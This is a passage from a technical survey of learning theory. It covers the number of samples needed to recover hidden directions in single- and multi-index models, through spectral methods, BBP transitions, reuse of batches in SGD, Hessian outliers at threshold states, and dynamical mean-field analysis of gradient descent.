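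The quartic label $y=z^4-6z^2+3$ is a multiple of $h_4$, so its information exponent is 4. Its generative exponent is 2, since the label is even. One-pass SGD on the raw labels needs about $d^3$ samples, or a billion in 1000 dimensions. If we replace each label with one bit that records whether it exceeds 3, which happens exactly when $|z|>\sqrt6$, the one-bit formula $p(1-p)/s^2$ gives a spectral threshold of about 1.49 samples per dimension, or 1490 in 1000 dimensions. Here $p$ is the fraction of labels above the cutoff.

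The same idea works for every nonconstant polynomial. $|y|$ is very large only when $|z|$ is large, so a cutoff on $|y|$ always gives information about $z^2$. These polynomials therefore have $p_*\le2$, and Damian and colleagues show that $p_*=2$ only for even ones.

Higher exponents occur for other smooth functions, such as $y=z^2e^{-z^2}$, which has $p_*=4$. Almost every label is compatible with two values of $z^2$, one below 1 and one above. Weighted by probability density, their contributions to $\mathbb E[z^2-1\mid y]$ are proportional to $-1/\sqrt y$ and $+1/\sqrt y$, so they cancel exactly.

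For $p_*>2$, Damian and colleagues prove that statistical-query and low-degree algorithms need about $d^{p_*/2}$ samples, which is evidence that efficient algorithms in general do too. Statistical-query algorithms learn about the data only through noisy averages of functions they choose, and low-degree algorithms compute polynomials of the data whose degree grows slowly with $d$. Exhaustive search needs only order $d$ samples.

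An algorithm of theirs reaches this rate, and for even $p_*$ it begins with an eigenvector. For $p_*=4$ the matrix is, up to a constant factor,

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nT(y_i)\Big[(\|x_i\|^2-d-4)\,x_ix_i^\top-(\|x_i\|^2-d-2)\,I_d\Big].$$

Its expectation is $\beta\,ww^\top$ with $\beta=\mathbb E[T(y)(z^4-6z^2+3)]$. The factor $\|x_i\|^2-d-4$ brings out the fourth moment, but it fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2d}$ and so adds a great deal of noise. The eigenvalues of the noise follow a semicircle, as in the spiked Wigner model, and an outlier appears when

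$$\frac n{d^2}>\frac{2\,\mathbb E[T(y)^2]}{\beta^2}.$$

This is again a BBP transition, but at a critical value of $n/d^2$ instead of $n/d$. The critical value is about 0.73 for the label that records whether $0.5<|z|<1.61$, which has no finite $\delta_{\text{alg}}$. In 1000 dimensions that means about 730 samples per dimension, compared with an information-theoretic threshold of 3.1. Damian and colleagues prove the formula for the eigenvalues and confirm the eigenvector's behaviour in simulations. Larger tensors can lower the constant but require more computation, so it is not a limit for all algorithms.

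### Several directions: the generative leap

With several hidden directions, an algorithm can use those it has already found to find others. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extends the exponent to this case. At each stage, we treat the label and the projections onto the directions found so far as one combined label. We then find the lowest order at which this combined label changes a Hermite moment of the remaining projections, and add the directions that this moment reveals. The largest order over all stages is the generative leap exponent, again written $p_*$.

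The parity $\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2z_3)$ has exponent 3, because only the third-order moment $\mathbb E[z_1z_2z_3\mid y]$ depends on the label. Adding $z_1^2$ to the label lowers the exponent to 2, because second moments then reveal $z_1$, and afterwards $z_2$ and $z_3$.

The required sample size is again of order $d^{p_*/2}$, or $d$ if that is larger, with a matching lower bound for low-degree algorithms. The algorithm does not need to know the channel. It multiplies Hermite tensors from pairs of different samples and weights each pair by how similar their labels are. It must leave out pairs of a sample with itself. For $p_*=3$, including them would raise the required sample size from $d^{3/2}$ to about $d^{5/3}$.

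Most standard examples have an exponent of at most 2, including polynomials, intersections of half-spaces and ReLU networks of any depth. *The Generative Leap* also shows that applying almost any linear transformation to the projections before computing the label reduces larger exponents to at most 2. For example, a parity of three perpendicular projections needs $d^{3/2}$ samples, but order $d$ is enough if the three directions meet at generic angles.

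### Using each sample twice

Ordinary training uses the raw labels, so the information exponent $p$ might be expected to determine how many samples it needs. The gradient of the squared loss depends on the label $y$ only through its product with a function of the input. A known lower bound suggests that efficient algorithms that rely on noisy averages of such products need about $d^{p/2}$ samples. One-pass SGD can reach this rate if we smooth the loss. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues conjectured that SGD could not do better even if it reused its data.

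Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, disproved this. To see how reuse helps, take a neuron with activation $g$, start from zero weights and make two steps of size $\eta/d$ on the same sample. We keep only the part of the gradient that contains the label. The first step changes the weights by $(\eta/d)\,g'(0)\,y\,x$. Since $\|x\|^2\approx d$, the neuron's input on this sample is now about $\eta g'(0)\,y$. The second step is therefore proportional to

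$$y\,g'\big(\eta g'(0)\,y\big)\,x .$$

Averaging this over the data gives an average of the inputs weighted by a nonlinear preprocessing function, although the training loss still contains the raw label.

For $y=z^3-3z$, we can expand $g'$ in powers of $y$. The terms in $y$ and $y^2$ are uncorrelated with $z$, but $\mathbb E[y^3z]=324$, so the second step generally has a component along the signal if $g$ has a nonzero third derivative at zero. This would not happen if the second step used a new sample, because the weights after the first step would not depend on that sample's label.

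Dandi and colleagues call this effect hidden progress, because after the first step the weights carry information about the labels even though their overlap with the signal is still zero. AMP removes this same echo with its correction terms. It doesn't need the echo because it already applies a suitable nonlinear function to the labels.

For sufficiently smooth activations, Dandi and colleagues prove that two gradient steps on the same batch of $n=\delta d$ samples, for any fixed $\delta>0$, give a two-layer network positive overlap with every direction that some polynomial of the label correlates with. Their simulations used 5000 dimensions, three samples per dimension and one ReLU neuron. For the third Hermite polynomial, two steps on the same batch gave a positive overlap, while training on fresh batches gave none. For the fourth, neither method gave a positive overlap. The fourth polynomial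 is even, and no function of an even label correlates with $z$, so no fixed number of steps gives a positive overlap for such labels.

Labels that are even functions of the projection require a number of training steps that grows with $d$. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) analyse training of this length in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*. They show that a two-layer network that reuses its batches learns any polynomial of one projection from order $d$ samples, up to powers of $\log d$. The test error tends to zero, so the result covers prediction as well as weak recovery. The proof assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other and that different neurons have different polynomial activations. In an experiment with a standard ReLU network of 1024 neurons and the third Hermite polynomial as the target, repeated training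 on one batch reached a low test error with a sample size roughly proportional to $d$, while one-pass SGD did not achieve even weak recovery with order $d^2$ samples.

For general labels, Lee and colleagues obtain the rate $d^{p_*-1}$. The following table ignores logarithmic factors, and no entry can be below $d$.

| Method | General rate | Quartic label ($p=4$, $p_*=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD on raw labels | $d^{p-1}$ | $d^3$ |
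| One-pass SGD on a smoothed loss | $d^{p/2}$ | $d^2$ |
| SGD with reused batches | $d^{p_*-1}$ | $d$ |
| Best known noise-tolerant algorithms | $d^{p_*/2}$ | $d$ |

Reusing batches closes the gap for $p_*\le2$, but these results leave a gap for higher exponents. For $p_*=4$, the guarantee for SGD with reused batches requires $d^3$ samples, compared with $d^2$ for the matrix method.

### Many steps and several directions

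Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, extend this to several directions. They start a two-layer network from very small weights, so that its output is close to zero. If $L(f,y)$ is the loss for output $f$, each gradient step with a suitable step size and weight decay approximately multiplies the weight vector of every neuron by the matrix

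$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L'(0,y_i)\,x_ix_i^\top ,$$

where $L'$ is the derivative with respect to the output. This is a weighted covariance matrix, and the loss function determines the preprocessing. The squared loss gives weights proportional to $y$, so for a sum of two quartic Hermite polynomials the expected matrix contains no signal. The Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, limits the influence of large labels. Its derivative is therefore a nonlinear function of the label, and the signal reappears.

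The first layer must train for the right length of time. After $t$ steps, the noise has shrunk by a factor of about $(d/n)^{t/2}$. The weakest signal direction starts at about $1/\sqrt d$ and shrinks by $\kappa^{-t}$ relative to the strongest, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest signal eigenvalue. For the signal to exceed the noise, we need

$$n\ge\kappa^2d^{\,1+1/t}.$$

One step therefore requires order $d^2$ samples, and ten steps require about $d^{1.1}$. But if training runs too long, all neurons align with the strongest direction and the network loses the others. The best compromise is about $\sqrt{\log d/\log\kappa}$ steps, which requires $d^{1+o(1)}$ samples.

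The exponent approaches 1 slowly as $d$ grows. For $\kappa=2$ and $d=10{,}000$, the guarantee requires about $d^{1.55}$ samples, even before counting its constant and logarithmic factors. In a small experiment with two quadratic directions, Zhang and colleagues found that the exponent of the sample size a network needed did fall as $d$ grew. Their theorem assumes polynomial labels and requires a single matrix to reveal all directions, so it does not cover labels whose directions become visible only in stages.

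### Does repeating the data help with even labels?

For even labels, the first two passes cannot lower the information exponent below 2. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, show that further passes can still remove the factor $\log d$ from the required sample size. In the drift calculation for $p=2$, the overlap grows exponentially, so it needs order $\log d$ doublings to grow from $1/\sqrt d$ to a constant. One-pass SGD uses about $d$ new samples for each doubling. Full-batch gradient descent also needs order $\log d$ steps, but it can reuse the same data in every step.

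Kovačević and colleagues assume noiseless labels and a neuron with the same activation as the label function. They begin with the loss $-y\,\sigma(\langle v,x\rangle)$ on the unit sphere and gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size tends to zero. For $\sigma(z)=z^2$, repeating the data does not help. Gradient flow then amounts to power iteration on the weighted covariance matrix with $T(y)=y$, which the largest labels dominate. They prove that the overlap tends to zero whenever $n/(d\log d)$ does.

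They then truncate $\sigma$ smoothly so that it equals $z^2$ up to $z^2=M$ and is constant for large $|z|$. One-pass SGD still needs order $d\log d$ samples because the information exponent is still 2, but full-batch gradient flow needs only a constant times $M^4d$. The matrix in gradient flow changes with the current weights $v$, so the analysis has to cover all $v$ at once. With high probability, its two largest eigenvalues are close to 6 and 2 for every $v$ on the sphere, and its top eigenvector is close to the signal. This uniform version of the BBP transition implies that gradient flow from a random start ends near the signal, but it does not show how long that takes.

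For the squared loss, Kovačević and colleagues obtain a time bound and exact recovery. They start from random weights of length $d^{-15}$ and use a step size of at most a constant divided by $M^2$. After on the order of $\log d$ steps, the weights are close to the signal or its negative, and the remaining error then shrinks exponentially. The sample size is again a constant times $M^4d$, with $M$ large but fixed.

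The lower bound for one-pass SGD applies only to the loss on the sphere, with one sample per step and step sizes up to order $1/d$. No one has proved a lower bound for all batch sizes and step-size schedules, so a different one-pass method might also avoid the logarithm.

### What the rates leave out

Two methods with the same growth rate can still need very different amounts of data. *The Generative Leap* gives an extreme example with $r$ hidden directions:

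$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{r-1}z_i^2+\mathrm{sign}(z_1z_2\cdots z_r).$$

The exponent is 2, so the sample size is linear in $d$. The sum of squares reveals the subspace of the first $r-1$ directions, but it is unchanged by any rotation within that subspace. An algorithm must find the individual directions to use the sign term. Damian, Lee and Bruna conjecture that, because of this requirement, the optimal sample size grows at least like $d$ times an exponential in $r$.

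Constants also matter for a single direction. In noiseless phase retrieval, the optimal spectral method needs 0.5 samples per dimension, while Montanari and Wang predict a threshold of about 6.0 for gradient descent on one neuron with the smooth activation GeLU. Both sample sizes are of order $d$, but they differ by a factor of 12. In 10,000 dimensions, $\log d$ is about 9, so this constant increases the sample size more than an extra factor of $\log d$ would.

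## When does the curvature of the loss point towards the signal?

For an even label, the loss has almost no slope towards the signal at random weights, so the curvature determines whether the overlap grows. In a single-index model, the Hessian, which measures this curvature, is a weighted covariance matrix, so it can have its own BBP transition.

### The Hessian as a spectral matrix

Take phase retrieval with a single neuron whose weight vector $v$ has length one. Write $\hat z_i=\langle v,x_i\rangle$, so that the neuron predicts $\hat y_i=\hat z_i^2$ for the label $y_i=z_i^2$. Bonnaire and colleagues study the loss

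$$L(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{a+y_i},$$

where the constant $a>0$ sets how strongly the denominator limits the influence of large labels. Differentiating twice with respect to $v$ gives

$$\nabla^2L(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(y_i,\hat y_i)\,x_ix_i^\top,\qquad f(y,\hat y)=\frac{4(3\hat y-y)}{a+y}.$$

Reversing the sign gives the spectral matrix $D$ with weights $T=-f$. The loss function and the current predictions now determine the preprocessing. Keeping $v$ on the unit sphere subtracts a multiple of the identity from the Hessian, which shifts all eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

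The top eigenvector of $D$ is the bottom eigenvector of the Hessian. If its eigenvalue separates from the bulk and is negative after the shift, the loss curves downward along a direction that has positive overlap with the signal. Gradient descent can then follow this direction towards $w$ or $-w$.

A sample contributes negative curvature only if $\hat y<y/3$, that is, if the neuron underestimates its label by more than a factor of three. At a random $v$, these samples tend to have large labels, and their inputs vary more along the signal than in other directions. For $a=1$, averaging over the data gives a Hessian of $-4.98\,ww^\top$ on the sphere, so the expected loss curves downward along the signal and is flat in every other direction. At a fixed sample ratio, noise can hide this direction.

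### The threshold at a random start

A random $v$ is almost perpendicular to the signal, so the prediction is independent of the label. We can therefore treat the pair $(y,\hat y)$ as a single label with some irrelevant noise, and apply the conditions for an outlier with expectations over both variables. For $a=1$, Bonnaire and colleagues find that the Hessian at a typical random point has an eigenvector that correlates with the signal above a threshold of $\delta=1.13$. Their formulas closely matched the spectra of simulated Hessians in 4096 dimensions.

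By coincidence, AMP also needs $\delta=1.13$ for exact recovery in phase retrieval. The Hessian's threshold is for weak recovery by an eigenvector and depends on the loss, rising to about 2.16 when $a=0.1$, whereas AMP does not use this loss. The optimal spectral method needs only 0.5 samples per dimension, so both versions of the loss give a preprocessing function that is far from optimal.

### Threshold states

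Training can fail even when the Hessian is informative at the start. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had earlier studied where gradient flow gets stuck, using the loss $(y-\hat y)^2$ without a denominator. Their main idea came from the physics of glasses, where a system that descends a rugged energy landscape from a random start is expected to get stuck in threshold states, the most numerous minima. These states are marginally stable, meaning that the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum has its lower edge exactly at zero, so no direction leads downhill but some are almost flat.

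To find the loss at which this happens, they trained on random labels, which carry no signal, in 16,384 dimensions. The loss slowly levelled off at a value they call the threshold energy. With the true labels, the loss first approached nearly the same value. At $\delta=6$ it stayed there, at $\delta=18$ and $\delta=24$ it soon dropped to zero, and at $\delta=12$ only some runs escaped.

They also tracked the Hessian during a run with 2048 dimensions and $\delta=10$. After about 1210 iterations, as the loss crossed the threshold energy, one eigenvalue separated from the bulk, and the run then reached the signal. At a threshold state, the lower edge of the Hessian's bulk is at zero, so any eigenvalue that separates below it is immediately negative. A BBP transition therefore turns the threshold state from a trap into a saddle point with a descent direction towards the signal.

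Two conditions determine the sample ratio at which this happens: the bulk must end at zero, and the outlier must lie exactly at the bulk's edge. Both depend on the joint distribution of labels and predictions at a threshold state. The predictions are no longer independent of the labels there, because training has moved them towards the labels. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues approximated this distribution with the replica method and obtained a threshold of $\delta\approx13.8$.

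But in simulations with up to 8192 dimensions, a large fraction of runs succeeded at $\delta$ below about 7. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had no clear explanation for the mismatch.

Several steps in this argument are not rigorous. It assumes that threshold states trap gradient flow and are marginally stable, two assumptions from physics that the simulations support. The replica calculation also assumes that the set of minima has a simplified structure, known as one-step replica symmetry breaking. Lu and Li's theorem requires weights that depend on each input only through its projection on the signal, but after training the predictions depend on the whole data set. The prediction of a finite threshold was still notable because existing proofs for gradient descent from a random start needed $d$ times a power of $\log d$ samples.

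### A useful direction that disappears

To sample threshold states for their loss with $a=1$, Bonnaire and colleagues ran gradient descent while removing the component of $v$ along the signal at every step. The overlap stayed at zero while the loss fell to a plateau. They then inserted the resulting labels and predictions into the BBP conditions and found that threshold states become unstable towards the signal at $\delta=6.55$. A replica calculation gave 6.9, and they expect more accurate replica calculations to reduce the difference.

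Between 1.13 and 6.55 samples per dimension, the Hessian therefore points towards the signal at the start of training but not at the end. At $\delta\approx5.05$, for example, the outlier merges with the bulk at time 3 of the gradient flow. In the limit of infinite dimension, the overlap is still zero at that time, and training ends in an uninformative minimum.

The formula for $f$ suggests why the direction disappears. Gradient descent raises the predictions that are far too low, which cause the negative curvature. Once a sample fits exactly, its weight is $f=8y/(a+y)$, which is never negative. With only a few samples per dimension, the $d$ parameters can bring many predictions close to their labels without any overlap with the signal. As the fit improves, the Hessian loses the information about the signal it had at the random start.

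The choice of loss affects the two thresholds in opposite ways:

| | $a=1$ | $a=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Hessian becomes informative | 1.13 | 2.16 |
| Threshold states become unstable | 6.55 | 4.65 |
| Simulations that start near threshold states begin to succeed | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Reducing $a$ makes the random start less informative but lets training escape the threshold states with less data. A loss designed only for a good initial Hessian could therefore be a poor choice for training from random weights.

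### Why finite systems succeed early

While the Hessian has a negative outlier, the overlap grows exponentially, roughly as

$$\frac{e^{ct}}{\sqrt d},$$

where $c$ depends on the curvature. It needs a time of about $(\log d)/(2c)$ to reach a constant size. The time at which the outlier disappears, by contrast, does not grow with $d$. In a large enough system the outlier always disappears first. But "large enough" means a dimension that is exponential in the time available, and simulations rarely get there.

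Bonnaire and colleagues illustrate this with a run at $d=2048$ and $\delta=3.1$, less than half the threshold of 6.55. The initial overlap is typically about 0.02, so growth by a factor of 45 makes it of order one. The loss fell quickly to a plateau, but the overlap kept growing. At an overlap of about 0.4, the network reached a state that still had a descent direction towards $-w$, and it then recovered the signal up to its sign. Threshold states with zero overlap are stable at this sample ratio, but the run had already moved away from them.

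The effect weakens very slowly as the dimension grows. Multiplying $d$ by a million would make the necessary growth time only about 2.8 times as long. In simulations with 256 to 8192 dimensions, the sample ratio at which a given share of runs succeeded increased roughly in proportion to $\log d$. Success rates at these sizes are therefore weak evidence about the threshold in infinite dimension. A similar effect may explain why Sarao Mannelli and colleagues saw runs succeed far below 13.8.

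To suppress the early growth, Bonnaire and colleagues held the overlap at zero for 60,000 steps and then released the weights. The success curves for different dimensions now met near $\delta=5.5$ instead of drifting. This is much closer to 6.55, but they don't explain the remaining difference.

They also tried the opposite, starting gradient descent at the bottom eigenvector of the initial Hessian to use the favourable curvature before training destroys it. The final overlap with the signal was at least 0.99 from about $\delta=2.14$. For $\delta$ between 1.13 and 2.14, training ended with a positive but smaller overlap, so the landscape also has partly informative minima. Computing one eigenvector thus reduces the data needed for full recovery from around six samples per dimension in the large-size limit to about two.

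### Wider networks

Annesi and colleagues ask how the initial threshold changes when the network has more hidden units than it needs. Their network averages the squared outputs of $p$ units,

$$\hat y=\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^p\langle v_k,x\rangle^2,$$

while the labels still depend on one hidden direction. The Hessian now has $pd$ rows. Its diagonal blocks are weighted covariance matrices with weights proportional to

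$$\frac{\frac2p\,\langle v_k,x\rangle^2+\hat y-y}{a+y}.$$

For $p=1$ the numerator is $3\hat y-y$, as before. As $p$ grows, the first term vanishes and the average prediction $\hat y$ approaches 1. The random weights therefore add less and less noise to the preprocessing, and with the sign reversed it becomes

$$T(y)=\frac{y-1}{y+a}.$$

This has the same form as Mondelli and Montanari's function for phase retrieval, with $a+1$ in place of $\sqrt{2\delta}$. Terms that couple different hidden units have no effect on the threshold in this limit, which is

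$$\delta=\frac{a+1}{2}.$$

As $a$ goes to zero, the threshold approaches $1/2$, below which no estimator works. If the labels average $p^*$ squared projections instead of one, the threshold becomes $p^*(a+1)/2$. Annesi and colleagues let the dimension go to infinity before the width, so the result describes networks with many hidden units but far fewer than $d$.

Adding hidden units differs from averaging the Hessian of a single neuron over random weights. Averaging replaces $\hat y$ by 1 in $3\hat y-y$, which gives $T(y)=(y-3)/(y+a)$ up to a constant factor. The outlier conditions then give a threshold of $(a+3)/2$. For $a=1$ this is 2, compared with 1 for a very wide network and 1.13 for one random neuron. A wide network does better because each unit contributes only a small part of the output, so the term that produces the 3 in $3\hat y-y$ disappears.

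At intermediate widths, more hidden units usually lower the threshold. Beyond a width that depends on $a$, the overlap jumps at the transition instead of growing from zero, and near that width an extra unit can raise the threshold slightly. This probably does not matter in practice, because the noise eigenvalues of a finite matrix stay about $1/\log d$ away from the thin edge of the bulk, so an informative eigenvalue can stand out well before the predicted jump.

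Annesi and colleagues estimated how early this can happen by extrapolating the squared overlap down to zero. The sample ratio at which the overlap vanished decreased steadily with width in the cases they examined. However, *Discontinuous BBP transitions* finds strong variation between individual data sets near such a jump.

These results concern only the Hessian at random weights. How width changes the stability of threshold states, and therefore the outcome of training, remains an open question.

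### Counting minima and testing their stability

Sampling threshold states by simulation leaves open which minima matter and how many there are. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, calculate both the number of minima and their stability. They begin with the Kac–Rice formula for the expected number of critical points, where the gradient is zero:

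$$\mathbb E[\text{number}]=\int p_v(0)\;\mathbb E\Big[\big|\det\nabla^2L(v)\big|\;\Big|\;\nabla L(v)=0\Big]\,dv .$$

Here $p_v(0)$ is the probability density of the gradient at $v$, evaluated at zero, and the integral is over the sphere. The determinant corrects for how fast the gradient changes near a zero. In high dimension the expected number of critical points of the chosen kind behaves like $e^{\Sigma d}$, so if $\Sigma$ is negative, there are almost certainly none.

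To count minima, we would have to require that every eigenvalue of the Hessian be nonnegative. Maillard and colleagues require only that at most a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues be negative and that the curvature along the signal be nonnegative. Every minimum meets these weaker conditions, so counting the critical points that meet them gives an upper bound on the number of minima. Without the condition on the signal direction, the exponent at zero overlap would stay positive at every finite sample ratio.

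The calculation also predicts the joint distribution of labels and predictions at the points it counts, on which the BBP conditions depend. It avoids a weakness of applying Lu and Li's theorem to trained weights, because it fixes $v$ first and considers data sets for which $v$ is a critical point. Given the labels and predictions, the remaining coordinates of the inputs are then still Gaussian, apart from the linear constraint that the gradient is zero.

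For $a=0.01$ and zero overlap, the BBP conditions show that the points counted as minima become unstable well before $\delta=7.49$, the largest $\delta$ at which the count predicts any. Those with the highest loss develop a descent direction at $\delta=2.76$, and those with the lowest loss at $\delta=4.39$. At $\delta=6.5$ the exponent of the count is still about 0.007, so in 10,000 dimensions the expected number of these points is about $10^{30}$. All of them are predicted to have a negative Hessian eigenvalue whose eigenvector correlates with the signal.

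The count does not detect the instability because a single eigenvalue changes neither the fraction of negative eigenvalues nor the exponential growth rate of the determinant. Requiring nonnegative curvature along the signal $w$ does not exclude the instability either, because the eigenvector only partly overlaps with $w$, so the loss can curve upward along $w$ and downward along a nearby direction.

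Maillard and colleagues compared these predictions with gradient descent in 512 dimensions, again holding the overlap fixed before releasing the weights. Unsuccessful runs ended at losses inside the predicted range and close to the loss at which minima are most numerous. The Hessian spectra and the distributions of labels and model outputs also matched the theory well. Even with zero overlap, the model outputs closely matched the labels, as expected if fitting the data removes the initial descent direction.

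Training began to succeed close to the sample ratio at which the most numerous minima become unstable. The earlier method of Bonnaire and colleagues also puts the transition for this loss at about $\delta=4$. For $a=1$, the new calculation gives 5.94, compared with about 5.5 in the earlier simulations and 6.55 from sampled threshold states. The new runs in 512 dimensions reached a 50% success rate at a sample ratio between 4.15 and 5.20, but the transition was not sharp at that size. Training that starts with a positive overlap succeeds at clearly smaller sample ratios than the theory predicts.

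The main theoretical limitation is that the formula gives the number of minima averaged over data sets. A few exceptional data sets with enormously many minima can dominate this average, so a positive exponent does not prove that a typical data set has any. The idea that the most numerous minima are the ones that trap gradient descent is also only a working hypothesis, since nobody has calculated the sizes of their basins of attraction.

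The starting formulas have a firmer basis, because *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025) makes the Kac–Rice approach rigorous for empirical losses. The loss is not Gaussian, so the paper applies the approach to a Gaussian process related to the gradient. Maillard and colleagues reduce the formulas to a few numerical parameters with the level of rigor usual in theoretical physics, and they have not proved that the solutions they find are unique.

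### Hessians on fresh data

Much of the difficulty comes from using the same data to train the weights and to compute the Hessian. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* by computing the Hessian from new samples. They prove exact formulas for the limits of the bulk, the outliers and their eigenvectors when the loss depends on a fixed number of projections of Gaussian-mixture data. These limits depend on the current weights only through their inner products with one another and with the means of the mixture components. Known differential equations describe how these inner products change under online stochastic gradient descent, so the formulas can be used to track the spectrum throughout training.

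Their detailed example is logistic regression, which classifies points drawn from several Gaussian clusters. Whether the initial Hessian has outliers depends on the noise level, and the critical level differs between common initializations. When several outlier eigenvalues are equal, the first steps of training separate them. One grows, and its eigenvector correlates with the mean of a class, while the others shrink. To first order, the bulk does not change during these steps.

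In phase retrieval, the Hessian can point towards the signal when computed from fresh samples but not when computed from the training data. Suppose gradient descent has reached a threshold state with zero overlap. For a new input, the projection on the weights is independent of the projection on the signal, just as at a random start. With $a=1$, a Hessian computed from fresh samples would therefore still point towards the signal at every $\delta>1.13$, while the Hessian of the training data does so only at $\delta>6.55$. The training Hessian lacks this direction at smaller $\delta$ because the weights have adapted to the training samples.

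Outliers can also appear in other matrices during training. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, describe a BBP transition in the weight matrices. But for gradient descent on a fixed data set, the relevant curvature is that of the training loss, whose Hessian Montanari and Wang have since analysed rigorously along the training path.

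## At what sample ratio does a trained network find the hidden direction?

Montanari and Wang derive a threshold from the Hessian along the actual path of gradient descent. Earlier physics predictions had to assume where training gets stuck. The network is

$$\hat y(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma\big(\langle v_j,x\rangle+b_j\big),$$

and full-batch gradient descent with step size $\eta$ trains only the weight vectors $v_j$, which start as random unit vectors. The output weights $a_j$ and biases $b_j$ stay fixed, and the number of neurons $m$ does not grow with $d$.

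In this theory, training has two phases. Within a bounded number of steps, the network learns the easy directions and partly overfits the data. It then slows down near a point where the gradient is small, and can learn the hard directions only if the loss curves downward towards them. For a generic symmetric function of two projections, the network finds the sum of the two signals in the first phase and has to find their difference in the second. In phase retrieval, the only direction to learn is a hard one, so the network only overfits in the first phase.

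### An exact description of the first steps

Take a single neuron with $a=1$ and $b=0$, and let $u_i(t)=\langle v(t),x_i\rangle$ be its projection of training input $i$ after $t$ steps. With a loss $\ell(y,\hat y)$, whose derivatives are with respect to $\hat y$, gradient descent is

$$v(t+1)=v(t)-\frac\eta n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i(t)\,x_i,\qquad r_i=\ell'\big(y_i,\sigma(u_i)\big)\,\sigma'(u_i).$$

Each training sample affects its own projection. Since $\|x_i\|^2\approx d$, the term with $x_i$ in this update changes $u_i$ by $-(\eta/\delta)\,r_i(t)$, which usually moves the prediction towards the label. This effect, which is absent for new inputs, lets the network fit its training labels without learning anything about the signal.

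Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) keeps track of all these echoes at once. It replaces the $n$ training projections by one random process,

$$u(t)=W(t)-\frac\eta\delta\sum_{s<t}R(t,s)\,r(s),$$

whose distribution matches that of a typical training sample. $W(t)$ is a Gaussian process with the distribution of a new input's projections, and $R(t,s)$ measures how strongly a small push at step $s$ still affects the weights at step $t$, with $R(t,t-1)=1$. A second equation describes a typical coordinate of the weight vector. Together, the two equations determine $R$ and the covariance of $W$, one step at a time, at a cost that does not depend on $n$ or $d$.

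For example, suppose that $\eta=1.5$, $\delta=6$, $u=0$, $\sigma'(0)=1/2$ and $\ell'=-1$. Then $r=-1/2$, and one step raises the projection of this training input by 0.125.

Physicists developed DMFT for disordered magnets. In *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021) proved that it holds for a class of algorithms that includes gradient descent on small networks. They divide time into short steps, rewrite each step as a form of AMP and apply state evolution. In the resulting equation for the weights, the sample ratio $\delta$ sets the size of the memory terms, which are of order $1/\delta$, and of the random noise, which is of order $1/\sqrt\delta$. Neither is negligible at a fixed $\delta$, but both disappear as $\delta$ grows, leaving gradient descent on the expected loss.

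With an even label, the process $W$ is independent of the signal projection $z$. The trained projection $u(t)$ therefore depends on $z$ only through the label, and given $y$ and $u(t)$, the values $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely. The gradient is an average of the inputs with weights that depend on $y$ and $u(t)$, so its component along the signal vanishes in the limit. The same argument then applies to the next step.

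Montanari and Wang prove by this kind of induction that the weights stay uncorrelated with every hard direction after any fixed number of steps. Applying a function to each coordinate of the weights from all these steps does not produce a correlation either. Dandi and colleagues had already proved that, under suitable conditions on the network, a bounded number of steps finds the easy directions at any $\delta>0$.

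### A Hessian computed from the training data

For one neuron, the Hessian after $t$ steps is

$$H(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nG_i\,x_ix_i^\top,\qquad G=\ell''\big(y,\sigma(u)\big)\,\sigma'(u)^2+\ell'\big(y,\sigma(u)\big)\,\sigma''(u).$$

The weights $G_i$ depend on the whole data set, because every input has influenced $v(t)$. Existing theorems for weighted covariance matrices do not cover weights with this dependence.

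Montanari and Wang solve the problem by Gaussian conditioning. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. The labels and the first $t$ steps use $X$ only through its products with a few vectors: the signal, the successive weight vectors and the successive vectors of $r_i$. Given the results of these multiplications, a Gaussian matrix is the sum of a known part of low rank and an independent Gaussian matrix, restricted to the directions the algorithm has not used. The Hessian therefore becomes

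$$H(t)=\frac1n X_{\text{new}}^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(G_1,\dots,G_n)\,X_{\text{new}}+\text{a matrix of bounded rank},$$

where $X_{\text{new}}$ is independent of the weights $G_i$. The first term determines the bulk, and the second can add only a bounded number of outliers.

Montanari and Wang locate the outliers by reducing the eigenvalue equation to a determinant of fixed size. For one neuron and one signal, the matrix has $2(t+2)$ rows after $t$ steps, or 24 after ten. In the limit, the determinant splits into a factor for the hard directions and a factor for everything else. Only zeros of the first factor give eigenvectors that correlate with the hard directions. Zeros of the second factor can also produce outliers, so an outlier in a plot of the Hessian's eigenvalues may be unrelated to the hard directions.

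For a single hard signal, an informative outlier lies at a position $\lambda$ below the bulk that satisfies

$$\lambda=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{G}{1+gG}\Big]-\frac1{\delta g},\qquad \lambda=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{G\,z^2}{1+gG}\Big].$$

As before, $g>0$ is the normalized trace of the noise resolvent. These are the equations for the spectral matrix $D$ with $T=-G$, except that the expectations are now over the joint distribution of $z$, the label and the trained projection $u(t)$. DMFT gives this distribution.

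Gradient descent moves away from a point only along directions of negative curvature, so separation from the bulk is not enough and $\lambda$ must also be negative. Let $\delta^*(t)$ be the sample ratio at which such a solution first appears. The network threshold is its limit for long training,

$$\delta_{\text{NN}}=\lim_{t\to\infty}\delta^*(t),$$

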